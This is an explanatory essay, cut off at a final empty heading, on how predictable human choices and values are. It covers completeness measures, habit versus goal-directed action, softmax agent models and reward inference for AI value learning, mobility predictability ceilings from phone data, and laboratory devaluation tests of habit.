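# How predictable human behaviour and values are, and what follows for modelling people as agents

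## What it means to predict a person and to model one as an agent

Research on the predictability of human behaviour asks how far an observer can foretell what people will choose, do and value, and from what information. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have mostly studied this question separately. Psychologists study habits and when people stop to think. Economists write down formal theories of choice and test them, often on choices between gambles. Computer scientists train programs on records of what people did or said they liked. Much of this work treats a person as an agent, someone who has goals and beliefs and acts on them. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) observe in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that people ordinarily explain behaviour this way. For example, a scientist runs an experiment because she believes it will produce data and she wants the data.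 Whether predicting people requires treating them as agents, and whether good predictions would show that they are agents, are separate questions, and both depend on what one is trying to predict.

### Four targets of prediction

One target of prediction is the average choice of a population, such as the share of commuters who will give up the train if fares rise. Individual quirks tend to cancel out in an average, and circumstances explain much of what remains. Herbert Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), takes an example from the economist Gary Becker. When the price of a good rises, people as a group buy less of it. Becker pointed out that this would happen on the whole even if households chose by whim or inertia, because a higher price shrinks what they can afford. Almost any account of the individual therefore gives the right forecast for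 the population, so a correct forecast is poor evidence for any one account, though some economists took such regularities as support for the theory that buyers maximise their satisfaction.

Predicting a particular person's choice is harder than predicting how many people in a population will make it. Suppose 70 in 100 commuters would stay with the train after the fare rise. A forecaster who knows this can predict how many will stay, but still cannot tell whether a particular commuter is one of the 70.

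Predicting what she will do next in a familiar setting is different again, and often easier, because there is a record of what she has done before. Someone who has watched her take the 7:42 every weekday for a year can predict that she will take it tomorrow, and will probably be right. They can do this without any view about her reasons, but the prediction may be useless on the day she changes jobs.

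The last target is her values, meaning what she considers important and how she would settle a conflict between two things that matter to her. Values are harder to score than choices. An observer can check a forecast of her answers to a questionnaire, but cannot tell from the questionnaire whether those answers were true of her. Values also differ from preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses "preference" to mean only an ordering of two options. Such an ordering leaves out why one option seemed better, and without that reason it is hard to tell how she would judge an option she has not yet been asked about.

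### Baselines, ceilings and completeness

Forecasters usually report their success as a percentage of correct predictions or as an average error, but neither figure means much unless we know the best score the problem allows. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*. Predicting the direction of a share price correctly 55% of the time from past returns is strikingly good, while predicting the movement of the Earth with the same accuracy from the masses and positions of the sun and the other planets is very bad.

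Two reference points help interpret a prediction score. The naive baseline is the score of a prediction that uses no information about the person or the theory under test, such as a coin flip or the same answer for everyone. If 90 people in 100 turn down an offer, the rule "everyone declines" is right 90% of the time, and a sophisticated model with 91% accuracy is one percentage point better. The prediction ceiling is the best score that any predictor could reach from the given information, because the remaining variation is noise. If the score measures error, the ceiling is the lowest achievable error.

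With enough observations of the same situation, an analyst can often estimate that limit by finding the best single prediction and measuring how much error remains. In the fare example, no method that uses only the size of the increase can predict individuals' choices with more than 70% accuracy, because the best guess for everyone is "stays".

Fudenberg and colleagues combine the two reference points in a measure they name completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over the naive baseline that a model attains:

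completeness = (naive error − model error) ÷ (naive error − lowest achievable error)

If the naive error is 100, a model's error is 60 and the lowest achievable error is 50, the model has removed 40 of the 50 removable units of error, so its completeness is 80%. A better theory could remove only 10 more units with the same information, even though an error of 60 may look poor.

The qualification "in the same information" matters because noise here means whatever the measured facts leave unexplained, and some of it may be predictable from other facts. Suppose the analyst also learns each person's income and past choices, and the lowest achievable error drops from 50 to 20. The old model still has an error of 60, but its completeness has fallen to 40/80, or 50%. Completeness also depends on the selection of cases, since an experimenter can pick questions that a theory predicts well. A completeness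 value therefore applies to a theory only for a particular set of measurements and problems. The values that Fudenberg and colleagues computed for theories of risky choice, play in games and the perception of randomness differ widely.

### Habit, goals and deliberation

A habit is a learned link between a cue and an action that lets the cue prompt the action without a fresh decision. According to *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021), the link forms when a person repeats a rewarded action in a stable setting. Memory gradually ties the action to features of that setting, such as the place, the time of day or the preceding action. Eventually the cue alone brings the action to mind, though a person with the motive and the opportunity can still override it. The paper opens with an example from other psychologists, in which a professor walks to the door he has used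 for years although he knows that builders have closed it.

Goal-directed action is action chosen for its expected outcome. It depends on knowing what the action will cause and what that outcome is worth at the moment, as Griffiths, Morris and Balleine (2014) set out formally in *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*. If either changes, the action should change. Someone who would go to the kitchen for coffee will stay in her chair if she has already had enough or learns that the tin is empty. Habits are much less sensitive to such changes, or not sensitive at all.

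Wood and colleagues distinguish actions that depend on a goal from actions that merely line up with one, though the two can look identical from the outside. Fastening a seatbelt serves safety, but a driver who does it out of habit every morning need not have safety in mind, even unconsciously. Such a habit serves the goal as long as circumstances stay as they were when the habit formed.

Not all goal-directed action involves deliberation, the effortful comparison of options before acting. A man who takes the stairs because the lift is out of order is pursuing a goal, but he hardly compares any options. Deliberation can also happen long before the action, as when a family spends weeks choosing a school and then drives there for six years without reconsidering.

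People deliberate so little partly because deliberation takes time and effort, and Simon's idea of bounded rationality takes such limits into account. Economic theory had assumed that people know their options well, have a stable and complete ranking of outcomes, and can calculate which option ranks highest. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon found no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity, and he proposed instead to model an agent with the information and computing power of a real organism. In one of his examples, a house seller receives offers one at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. He settles on an acceptable price, $15,000, and sells to the first buyer who meets it. Simon called this satisficing. The acceptable price, or aspiration level, rises when good offers are plentiful and falls when they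 are scarce. The seller still has a goal and pursues it sensibly, but the order in which buyers turn up now affects what he does, and an observer who assumed that he had compared all the offers would misjudge him.

Dual-process theories divide thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, effortful ones. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend a version with fairly few defining features. Type 1 processes run autonomously and do not require working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate what they are thinking about. Type 2 processes do require it, and they let people reason about hypothetical situations while keeping them separate from the real one. Type 1 processes supply a default response, and Type 2 processes may or may not intervene. Evans and Stanovich treat the other contrasts in popular accounts, such as unconscious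 versus conscious and biased versus correct, as only correlates of the two types, so the speed of an answer does not determine whether it is right. Type 1 includes habits but also many other processes, so evidence of fast thinking is not enough to show that a behaviour is habitual.

Critics of dual-process theories object that the definitions are vague, that the supposed features of each type of process often do not occur together, and that a single kind of process, or a continuum, could produce the same data. Evans and Stanovich accept that the first two objections apply to many versions of the theory, including some of their own earlier writing, but they reject the third.

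### The agent model

An agent model describes a person as having goals, beliefs and some way of turning them into actions. Computer scientists write the goals as a reward function, which gives each situation or action a score for how much the agent wants it. The beliefs are what the agent takes to be true or likely. The planner is the procedure, good or bad, that turns the reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what the agent does in each situation.

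The commuter's reward function might add points for reaching work before nine and subtract points for crowding. Her beliefs include when the 7:42 will arrive. Her planner might compare every train on the timetable each morning, choose the first tolerable one, or repeat whatever she did yesterday. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats beliefs as part of the planner, which then contains all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Either way, the model separates a person's behaviour into something they want and a way of pursuing it, which need not be rational.

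To use the model on real choices one has to specify the planner, and by far the most common specification is the softmax choice rule, which many papers term Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people choose better options more often, with the odds growing exponentially in the difference in value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a))

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a, V(a) is its value to the person, and β (beta) sets how closely choice follows value. The probability of each option is its right-hand side divided by the sum of the right-hand sides for all options. If the 7:42 is worth 3 to the commuter and the 7:55 is worth 2, she takes the 7:42 about 73% of the time when β = 1 and about 95% of the time when β = 3. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she takes the better train approaches 100%.

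The result depends only on the product of β and the difference in value. A commuter with β = 1 and a difference of 3 between the trains also takes the 7:42 on 95% of days. So an observer can't infer from the percentage alone whether she has a weak preference and chooses carefully, or has a strong one but is careless.

The rule is convenient, and it captures the fact that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. It also has some odd implications. If a train and a coach are equally attractive, each gets half the passengers, but adding a second, identical coach company cuts the train's share to a third, even though the train has not changed. More seriously, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress, softmax treats all error as random scatter around the best option, whereas people also err systematically. Under any positive β, the better option must be the more frequent choice.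 If the commuter takes the worse train nine days in ten because she misread the timetable, a softmax model that leaves out her false belief cannot represent her choices as a mistake, and anyone fitting it would infer that she likes that train.

The reward function gives every option a single number, which assumes that any two options can be ranked as better, worse or equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's values always allow this. They give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving somewhere with material security but no political freedom. She may have no way to weigh freedom against security until she has to invent one in order to choose.

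### Predicting the commuter without knowing what she wants

A program with a year of journeys by the woman on the 7:42 can predict her train correctly nearly every morning with one rule, "weekdays, 7:42". That rule describes her policy, or at least the part of it that is visible. Several different motives and beliefs could produce the same journeys. She may value the quiet carriage, which only that train has. She may want above all to reach her desk early, but wrongly believe that the 7:30 no longer runs. Or perhaps she chose the train years ago to fit the school day of a child who has since left home, and now takes it out of habit when she sees the time on the station clock. Another year of journeys would improve the forecast slightly but would not help show what she wants.

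A change in circumstances would help. If the railway moved the quiet carriage to the 7:55, the first woman should follow it and the other two should not. But such tests narrow down the possible goals only for someone who has already limited which goals to consider. Some psychologists hold that all action serves a goal, even habitual action, and explain the professor at the closed door by a residual goal of using his old entrance. Wood and colleagues answer that this claim is untestable in practice, because its defenders can always propose another goal, however many are ruled out. The mathematical version of the problem is worse. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who already predicts a person perfectly, and so has nothing left to learn from watching, cannot infer the person's reward function without assumptions about the planner.

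A railway can decide how many carriages to run without knowing its passengers' motives. But designers of AI systems that learn from people usually want the system to do more than repeat what people did. Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to learn a reward function instead of copying a policy: the system must outperform people, it must work in new surroundings, or its designers need to be able to interpret it. Suppose an assistant books tickets for a commuter who takes the 7:42 every weekday, and the line closes for repairs. The assistant can no longer repeat the old booking, so it needs to know whether to look for a quiet train or an early arrival. If the 7:42 was only a habit, the assistant might do best to ask.

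Developers of chatbots face the same need on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and the developer fits a reward function to their judgements and trains the model to score well on it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the method as assuming that people have a hidden reward function behind their stated preferences, or at least that it is reasonable to model them this way. Standard versions use softmax with one fixed β to model the noise in everyone's choices. The field has often not addressed how far the result can be called human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and report that most of them never define values and use preferences as a substitute.

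## Routine in daily life, measured by phone

A regular commuter is predictable because she repeats the same journey, and researchers have tried to measure how much of everyday life is similarly repetitive. Some interrupt people during the day to ask whether they thought about what they are doing before they began. Others analyse records of where people's phones have been. Questionnaires can reveal what people were thinking, but only as far as they can tell. Location records require no input from people, but they contain no information about their thoughts.

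### Prompts during the day

*Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002) measured routine before smartphones, using wristwatches that chimed every hour. At each chime, students at Texas A&M University wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. In the first study, 70 students recorded one activity per chime for a day. In the second, 209 students recorded everything they were doing, for two days. The researchers counted an activity as a habit if the student did it just about every day and usually in the same place. By that rule, 35% of the activities in the first study and 43% in the second were habits. The researchers had expected the second figure to be higher, because people who can list only one activity tend to pick one that needs their attention.

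They also checked whether the rule tracked a psychological difference. Two raters judged whether each thought related to the activity, and they were generous enough to count a student who thought about getting back into shape while eating as thinking about what she was doing. Even so, students were thinking about something else during 60% of habits in the first study, against 29% of other activities. The gap was smaller in the second study, at 51% against 36%. Repetition in a stable place does go with a wandering mind, but it is only a rough guide to whether an activity takes thought. The rule counts revising in the same library seat every day as a habit, even though revising takes thought. It doesn't count ordering the same pizza every Friday without looking at the menu.

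Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, prompted 105 adults in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week. Each time, participants reported what they were doing and how far they had started it out of habit, were doing it automatically and had intended to do it. Of the reported actions, 65% were started out of habit, 88% were carried out automatically and 76% matched their intentions.

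Habitual instigation means that a cue prompts the action, while habitual execution means that the person goes through its steps automatically, from practice. Someone who gets into her car at eight every weekday without deciding to, but then has to work out her way through an unfamiliar diversion, has started the drive by habit but is not carrying it out by habit. If she decides after some thought to visit her sister, then changes gear and checks her mirrors without noticing, she is carrying out the drive by habit but did not start it by habit. Exercise stood out in the study because people started it by habit more often than they did other activities, but carried it out by habit less often.

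Only instigation bears on which action a person will take, so the 65% matters more for prediction than the 88%. Some press coverage of *Life on autopilot* (2025) missed this distinction, with one headline saying that habit drives 90% of daily actions. People can carry out an action by habit after choosing it deliberately, as when someone spends an hour choosing a recipe and then chops the onions automatically. The distinction is also used in designing exercise programmes. *An app with brief behavioural support to promote physical activity*, the protocol for a trial in people who have had cancer, cites earlier findings that instigation habits predict whether people keep a behaviour up, and therefore advises participants to work on how they start.

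Habit and intention often coincide. In the study by Rebar and colleagues, 46% of actions were both habitual and intended, and *Life on autopilot* reports that 17% were habitual but unintended. The two overlap partly because people usually form habits by repeating something they meant to do. CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* gives the example of switching from cereal to overnight oats, which takes effort every morning at first but soon becomes effortless.

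However, the overlap does not show that habits are especially likely to be intended. If habit and intention were unrelated, about 49% of actions would be both habitual and intended (65% of 76%), slightly more than the 46% observed. Rebar's *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought* also reports that people intended 67% of their habitual actions, compared with 76% of all their actions. Most habits serve what people want because most actions do, though habits do so slightly less often.

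### What people can and cannot report

The earlier researchers inferred habit from frequency and place, while the later ones asked how automatic the action felt, so the rise from 43% to 65% is not good evidence that life has become more habitual since 2002. The share also depends on the cut-off for counting an action as a habit. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024), which appears to use the same 3,755 reports, gives the wording of the questions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the decision to act was something "I did automatically" and "I did without thinking". The average was 4.34, close to the middle of the scale, so a slightly stricter cut-off could lower the share of habits considerably. The same problem arises in *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)*, which scored 80 common behaviours from 0 to 100 for how habitual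 they were. Scores between 50 and 60 were the most common, and a threshold of 80 would have left very few habits.

More than two-thirds of the variation in the ratings that McLaurin and colleagues analysed was between moments in the same person's week, and the rest was between people. Knowing that someone usually acts from habit is therefore of fairly little help in predicting whether she is doing so now. People acted more automatically when they were sleepier than usual, but sleepiness explained only 2% of the variation.

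People can probably report some symptoms of habit, such as having acted without thinking, but they are much worse at reporting causes. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* describes an online experiment on helping, with 809 adults, and a study that tracked the coffee drinking of 112 American students as it happened. Habit strength predicted behaviour as well as, or better than, inner states such as mood, yet people explained their behaviour mainly by their inner states. They did so even when the researchers paid them for accuracy, and also when they were explaining someone else's behaviour.

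This suggests that people under-report habit, but they may also over-report it. *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior* points out that the usual questionnaire never mentions a cue. Someone who stepped around a puddle would also say that she did it without thinking, even if it wasn't a habit. The 65% is better read as the share of actions that people start without noticing a decision than as the share that a cue controls.

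### From a sequence of places to a maximum accuracy

Location records do not depend on introspection. In the best-known analysis, Song and colleagues (2010) used call records from 45,000 mobile phones, as Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) recount in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*. Each call placed the phone in the area around one mast, about three square kilometres on average, and the researchers sorted these locations into one-hour slots. They estimated that the best possible program could use a person's past locations to predict their location in the next slot about 93% of the time, with little variation between people.

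Song and colleagues measured how irregular each person's sequence of places was and used the result to estimate the maximum accuracy any prediction could reach, which was 93%. Nobody had built a program that achieved it.

Entropy measures irregularity as uncertainty, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. *Entropic measures of individual mobility patterns* (2013) describes three versions. The crudest counts only the number of places, N, and equals log₂ N, so four places give 2 bits. The second is better because it also accounts for how much time a person spends in each place. The third, the entropy rate, takes the order of visits into account as well. If a phone alternates strictly between home and work and spends half its time in each, the second version gives one bit, but the entropy rate is zero because each place determines the next.

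To estimate the entropy rate, researchers borrow a technique from data compression, the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which shortens a file by referring back to stretches that have occurred before. At each position i in a sequence of n places, they look for the shortest stretch starting there that has not appeared earlier, and write its length as Λᵢ. In a regular sequence these stretches are long, because one has to read far ahead before anything new turns up. The estimate is:

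entropy rate ≈ (n × log₂ n) ÷ (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ)

Suppose a phone's last eight locations were home, work, home, work, home, work, home and cinema, or HWHWHWHC. For each position, the estimate uses the length of the shortest sequence starting there that has not appeared earlier. At the fifth position, H, HW and HWH all appear in the first four entries but HWHC does not, so the length is 4. The eight lengths are 1, 1, 3, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 18. The estimated entropy rate is (8 × log₂ 8)/18 = 24/18, or about 1.33 bits per location.

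A result in information theory known as Fano's inequality turns this into an accuracy. Imagine a program that names the next place correctly with probability Π. Anyone who knows its guess is still uncertain about two things. One is whether the guess is right, which is worth H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) bits. The other arises only when the guess is wrong, and is which of the remaining N − 1 places is the right one. That is worth at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The total uncertainty about the next place cannot be more than these two together, and the highest possible accuracy is the one at which they only just account for it:

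entropy rate = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

The phone's sequence contains three places, so log₂(N − 1) is 1, and the right-hand side equals 1.33 when the accuracy is about 62%. No program should be able to predict this sequence more accurately than that.

That ceiling is strangely low for someone who broke a simple pattern once, because eight entries are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the phone had alternated between home and work for 999 entries before the trip to the cinema, the same calculation would give about 0.04 bits and a ceiling above 99%. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) makes this objection to the method in general. The estimate approaches the true entropy rate very slowly and is usually too high, especially when the record is short or the places are many. When it is too high, the supposed upper limit is too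 low, and a good program could beat it. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) adds that the method ignores links between movements that are far apart in time.

The formula can also set the ceiling too high, because it treats every place in a person's record as a possible next stop, though many are too far away to reach within the hour. For someone with five places and an entropy rate of 0.67 bits, the ceiling is 90%. If only two alternatives to the best guess are ever within reach, it falls to about 87.5%. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) reports that other researchers who made this correction found a limit of 81–85% instead of 93%.

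### Staying put counts as success

The more damaging objection is that the 93% includes easy predictions that people will stay where they are. A person who is at home at three in the morning will almost certainly be at home at four, and predicting this counts as a success. Ikanovic and Mollgaard tested how much this matters with location data from the phones of 604 people, mostly students in Copenhagen. Using time slots and areas similar to those of Song and colleagues, they found a ceiling of 95.5%, but a rule that always predicts "same place as now" was right 88.3% of the time.

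That rule is the proper naive baseline here, and knowing the person's habits can add only about seven percentage points to its accuracy. A program that was right 93% of the time would have a completeness of about 65%, which is respectable but much less surprising than the raw score. Shorter time slots or larger areas also inflate the score, because they make the person more likely to be in the same area in the next slot. As the slots shrink or the areas grow, accuracy approaches 100% whatever the person is like.

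Ikanovic and Mollgaard therefore removed the time people spent staying put and kept only the order of the places, so the task was to predict where a person would go next when she moved. The ceiling fell to 71.1%. A simple program that chose the place that had most often followed the current one was right 39.8% of the time. Cuttone and colleagues analysed 454 students from the same project with different settings and found nearly the same ceiling, 68%, and accuracy, about 40%. The agreement shows that the results do not depend on how one defines a place, though both teams studied much the same students. Ceilings differ for other records, and *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) reports a typical ceiling of about 50% for one set of check-ins, where people choose which visits to record.

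| Task | Simple rule | Accuracy of the rule | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location in the next hour (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | same place as now | 88.3% | 95.5% |
| Next place visited (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | usual successor of the present place | 39.8% | 71.1% |
| Next place visited (Cuttone and colleagues) | usual successor of the present place | about 40% | 68% |

Much of the difficulty in predicting people's moves comes from new places. Cuttone and colleagues found that 20–25% of the students' moves were to somewhere they had not been before, and that the students went to about 70% of their places only once. A program that can choose only among places already in the record will miss every move to a new place. In Ikanovic and Mollgaard's data, people who divided their time among more places were harder to predict, and extroverts were slightly harder to predict than other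 people. How far people travelled made no difference.

### Predictability as a measure of habit

These studies measure how regular behaviour is, but not whether habit produces that regularity. Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues (2023) use predictability as their measure of habit in *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data*, the supplement to their article on habit formation. They do so partly because they distrust questionnaires, and they cite a review of 47 studies in which people's reports of their digital media use correlated only moderately (0.38) with logs of their actual use.

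The researchers used records from a gym chain and from a company that tracks hygiene in hospitals. The gym records covered over 12 million check-ins by about 60,000 members over fourteen years, and the hospital records covered over 40 million occasions when some 5,000 staff could have washed their hands. The researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each person, predicting the behaviour from features of the situation and discarding features that did not help. They tested each model on the 15% of that person's records they had held back. For the gym, the features included the day of the week, the time since the last visit and the number of visits in the past seven days. For hand washing, they included whether the person was entering or leaving a room and how often colleagues washed in that room.

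The models differed from person to person. On Mondays, 57% of gymgoers were more likely to visit and 11% were less likely. In the hospitals, the strongest predictor of handwashing was how often the person had washed on the previous shift, and the direction of this association was the same for everyone. The researchers then tracked how each person's predictability rose over time and considered the habit formed when it levelled off. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023) reports that this typically took months for going to the gym and weeks for washing hands, so there is no standard number of days for forming a habit.

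It is less clear that the gym-goers had formed a habit in the sense of a learned link between cue and action. Most of the variables that predict gym visits are calendar variables or the person's own recent visits, and neither has to work as a cue. A mother who goes on Mondays because her sister can look after the children that day is highly predictable, but she may decide afresh every week. Buyalskaya and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of automaticity. They also excluded anyone who went to the gym on more than 90% of days, because it is hard to fit a model to behaviour that hardly varies, and this may have removed the people with the strongest habits.

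The study's best evidence for habit is that the more predictable gymgoers responded less to a programme that encouraged extra visits. People acting out of habit should respond less to new rewards, but so should people with tight schedules. If Monday is a gymgoer's only free evening, a reward for going on Wednesdays won't change when she goes. Separating the two explanations requires changing the value of the outcome without changing the person's opportunities, which is easier in a laboratory.

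### When the surroundings change

If cues drive a habit, removing the cues should disrupt it. People who move house or change jobs lose many cues at once, so psychologists have proposed that these are good times to change behaviour (the habit discontinuity hypothesis). But a move also changes what things cost and how long they take. Buyalskaya and colleagues regard it as an open question whether habits weaken after a move because the cues have gone or because the old action has become less convenient.

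In voting, the effect of a familiar cue is hard to separate from that of convenience. One study found that turnout fell substantially when Los Angeles County merged polling places, and extra postal votes made up only part of the loss. People may have missed the familiar building that used to prompt them to vote, or may have been unwilling to travel further. Another study found that people who had not moved were more likely to vote, which could be explained in the same two ways.

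Experiments can hold convenience more nearly constant. In one that Buyalskaya and colleagues describe, cinema-goers with a strong popcorn habit ate stale popcorn while watching a film in a cinema, but much less of it in a meeting room. The setting also seems to matter while a habit is forming. *Context Stability in Habit Building Increases Automaticity and Goal Attainment* reports on students who set themselves a new study routine for six weeks. The routine became more automatic for those who tied it to a particular place and point in the day, such as in bed after brushing their teeth, than for those who did not.

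Outside experiments, disruption does not affect all habits alike. In *What Makes a Habit?*, Bürgler, Milyavskaya and colleagues (2026) reanalysed monthly surveys of 254 people over six months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some behaviours became more automatic and others less so, depending partly on how stable their context was. Regularity can also survive a severe shock, or return after it. Cuttone and colleagues cite a study of phone users in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, whose movements still had a predictability ceiling of 85%. But a high ceiling only means that a sequence is regular within itself, so someone with records from before an earthquake could still be wrong about where people would sleep after it.

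### Using a record of routine

Reviewing earlier studies, Wood, Quinn and Kashy conclude that past behaviour predicts an action better than stated intentions do if people have repeated it in a stable setting, and that intentions predict better if the action is new or the setting unstable. A modeller can use this rule to decide when to rely on records of past behaviour. The psychologist Icek Ajzen has objected that past behaviour may predict well only because questionnaires measure intentions badly. On his view, the woman who takes the 7:42 every day has a firm intention that her answers don't reflect. Wood, Quinn and Kashy reply that past behaviour still improves prediction in analyses that separate it from intention, mainly where habits have had a chance to form.

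Why people repeat a behaviour hardly matters for predicting what they will do tomorrow, but it matters once their timetable changes. Past behaviour used as a stand-in for habit cannot identify the reason. *A pragmatic behavior-based habit index for adherence to nebulized treatments among adults* notes this limit for patients who inhale medicine at home. Their past behaviour does not explain why they took a dose or how their behaviour might change.

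A record also doesn't distinguish the routines a person wants to keep from those she would gladly lose. If roughly one action in six is habitual and unintended, as in the study by Rebar and colleagues, a program that copies someone's routine will copy those actions too and score well for doing so. After she moves house, the program will score badly until her new routines form. Estimates by Buyalskaya and colleagues suggest that simpler routines might take weeks to become predictable again and more elaborate ones might take months.

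## Laboratory tests of whether people act from habit

To tell whether a gymgoer acts from habit or has a tight schedule, researchers would have to make the outcome of going worthless to her and see whether she still went. Psychologists have run this kind of test on rats since the early 1980s, with fairly consistent results. The test has worked poorly with people, and researchers still disagree about why.

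### The devaluation test in rats

The psychologists Adams and Dickinson devised the outcome devaluation test, which de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers then make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat gorge on them in its home cage or by pairing them with a chemical that causes nausea. Finally, the rat goes back to the training box, where it can press the lever but gets no pellets.

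Experimenters must withhold the pellets during the test, a procedure called testing in extinction, because otherwise the rat could learn by tasting them that pressing was no longer worthwhile. Without pellets, the rat can adjust only by combining two things it has already learned, that the lever produces pellets and that pellets are now bad.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for the devalued food than for food they still want, but after extensive training they keep pressing for it. Repetition seems to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit. However, the only evidence of habit in this test is a failure to adjust, so anything else that keeps an animal or a person pressing will also look like a habit.

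### One success and a series of failures in people

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the test for 31 people in a brain scanner. When one abstract image appeared, pressing one button earned M&Ms, and when another appeared, pressing a different button earned corn chips. People could press as often as they liked, but a reward became available only every ten seconds on average, a schedule that produces habits quickly in rats. Sixteen people trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day, and fifteen for twelve sessions over three days. Each person then ate one of the two snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the scanner for three minutes of pressing without rewards.

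The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten too much of, while the three-day group kept pressing for it about as much as for the other snack. Rats had shown the same pattern, and for years this result was the only demonstration that more training makes people's actions habitual.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the effect five times between 2011 and 2016. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to the left or right wrist. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. A student with a habit should still have pressed the pedal for that wrist, but those who had practised 33 times with each signal were no more likely to press it than those who had practised twice. A version with loud noise, a task that used instructions instead of real devaluation,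 and two repetitions of the snack experiment also failed to produce the effect. The original effect was so large that, by the usual calculation, 16 people should have been enough to detect it, and De Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 in each group.

Four laboratories then repeated the snack experiment with more than 300 people, having registered their analysis in advance. All three researchers from the original study took part, and Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) report the results in *Determining the effects of training duration*. People pressed less for the devalued snack at every site, and longer training made no statistically significant difference at any of them. When Pool and colleagues combined these data with those from the earlier snack experiments, the adjustment to devaluation was 0.54 on a standardised scale after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training, a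 difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Fast habits or failed devaluation

The averages concealed large differences between people. When Pool and colleagues sorted participants by how much their pressing had changed, they found two clusters, and people in the larger one had hardly changed theirs, even after a single day of training. They suggested that many people form habits on this task within one day, so two more days add little. In exploratory analyses, people with little anxiety and worry seemed to develop habits with training, while more anxious people seemed to act out of habit from the start.

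That could explain why the original study succeeded, since people who volunteer for scanner studies tend to be less anxious than volunteers for other experiments. But a team led by Rani Gera repeated the experiment in a scanner and still found no effect of training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, recount that result and propose a different explanation, that many participants still wanted the snack.

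Participants knew they would not have to eat what they earned during the test. They might have wanted the snack for later, thought that earning more would count as doing well, or pressed because lying there doing nothing was dull. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, from embarrassment or impatience. The researchers had checked that the eaten snack became less pleasant on average, but the average could have fallen a long way even if some people liked the snack as much as ever. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also find it implausible in theory that habits form so quickly. A habit that formed in a day would often form in situations about to change, and even if one day were enough to start a habit, three days should make it stronger.

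In their own experiment, 107 students in Málaga earned pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which added to a payment of up to €15. Of these students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The researchers then announced a crisis in which one treasure would cost money instead of earning it. Participants had no reason to save that treasure for later, as they might with a snack, and the other treasure kept its full value. When people eat too much of one snack, they tend to want the other less as well.

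Training again made no significant difference. Most people sharply reduced their pressing for the treasure that now cost money, but 36 of the 107 fell into a cluster that adjusted less. This cluster included 44% of the one-day group but only 23% of the three-day group. That does not fit well with the idea that habits had already peaked after one day, because extra training should then have left the share unchanged. Perhaps people who knew the game better were less likely to misunderstand the announcement.

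Even "adjusted less" can be misleading, because the score used to form the clusters depends on how fast people pressed to begin with. The score subtracts the change in pressing for the devalued reward from the change for the other reward. Someone who pressed three times a second for each, then stops pressing only for the devalued one, scores 3. Someone who does the same after pressing once every five seconds scores 0.2, close to the score of a person who ignored the change. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found people in their data who never pressed for the devalued reward but were still placed in the supposedly habitual cluster.

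Before the test, the students had rated how pleasant they now found each treasure. The more the announcement had affected a student's ratings, the more that student changed their pressing, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the snack data from Pool's and Gera's experiments and found the same relationship, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. People's pressing depended on how much less they liked the particular snack, but not on how much less hungry they had become.

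These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation probably explains some of the persistent pressing but perhaps not all of it, though pleasantness ratings are a crude measure. The experiment had no comparison group that ate snacks, and it changed both the type of reward and the way of devaluing it. A blunt warning about losing money may also prompt more thought than a full stomach does. The researchers' best reply is that the experiments that do show habits growing with training also use explicit instructions. On present evidence, a person who keeps pressing in the snack task may well be trying to get the snack, and the task cannot distinguish such people from those pressing out of habit.

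### Breaking the link between action and reward

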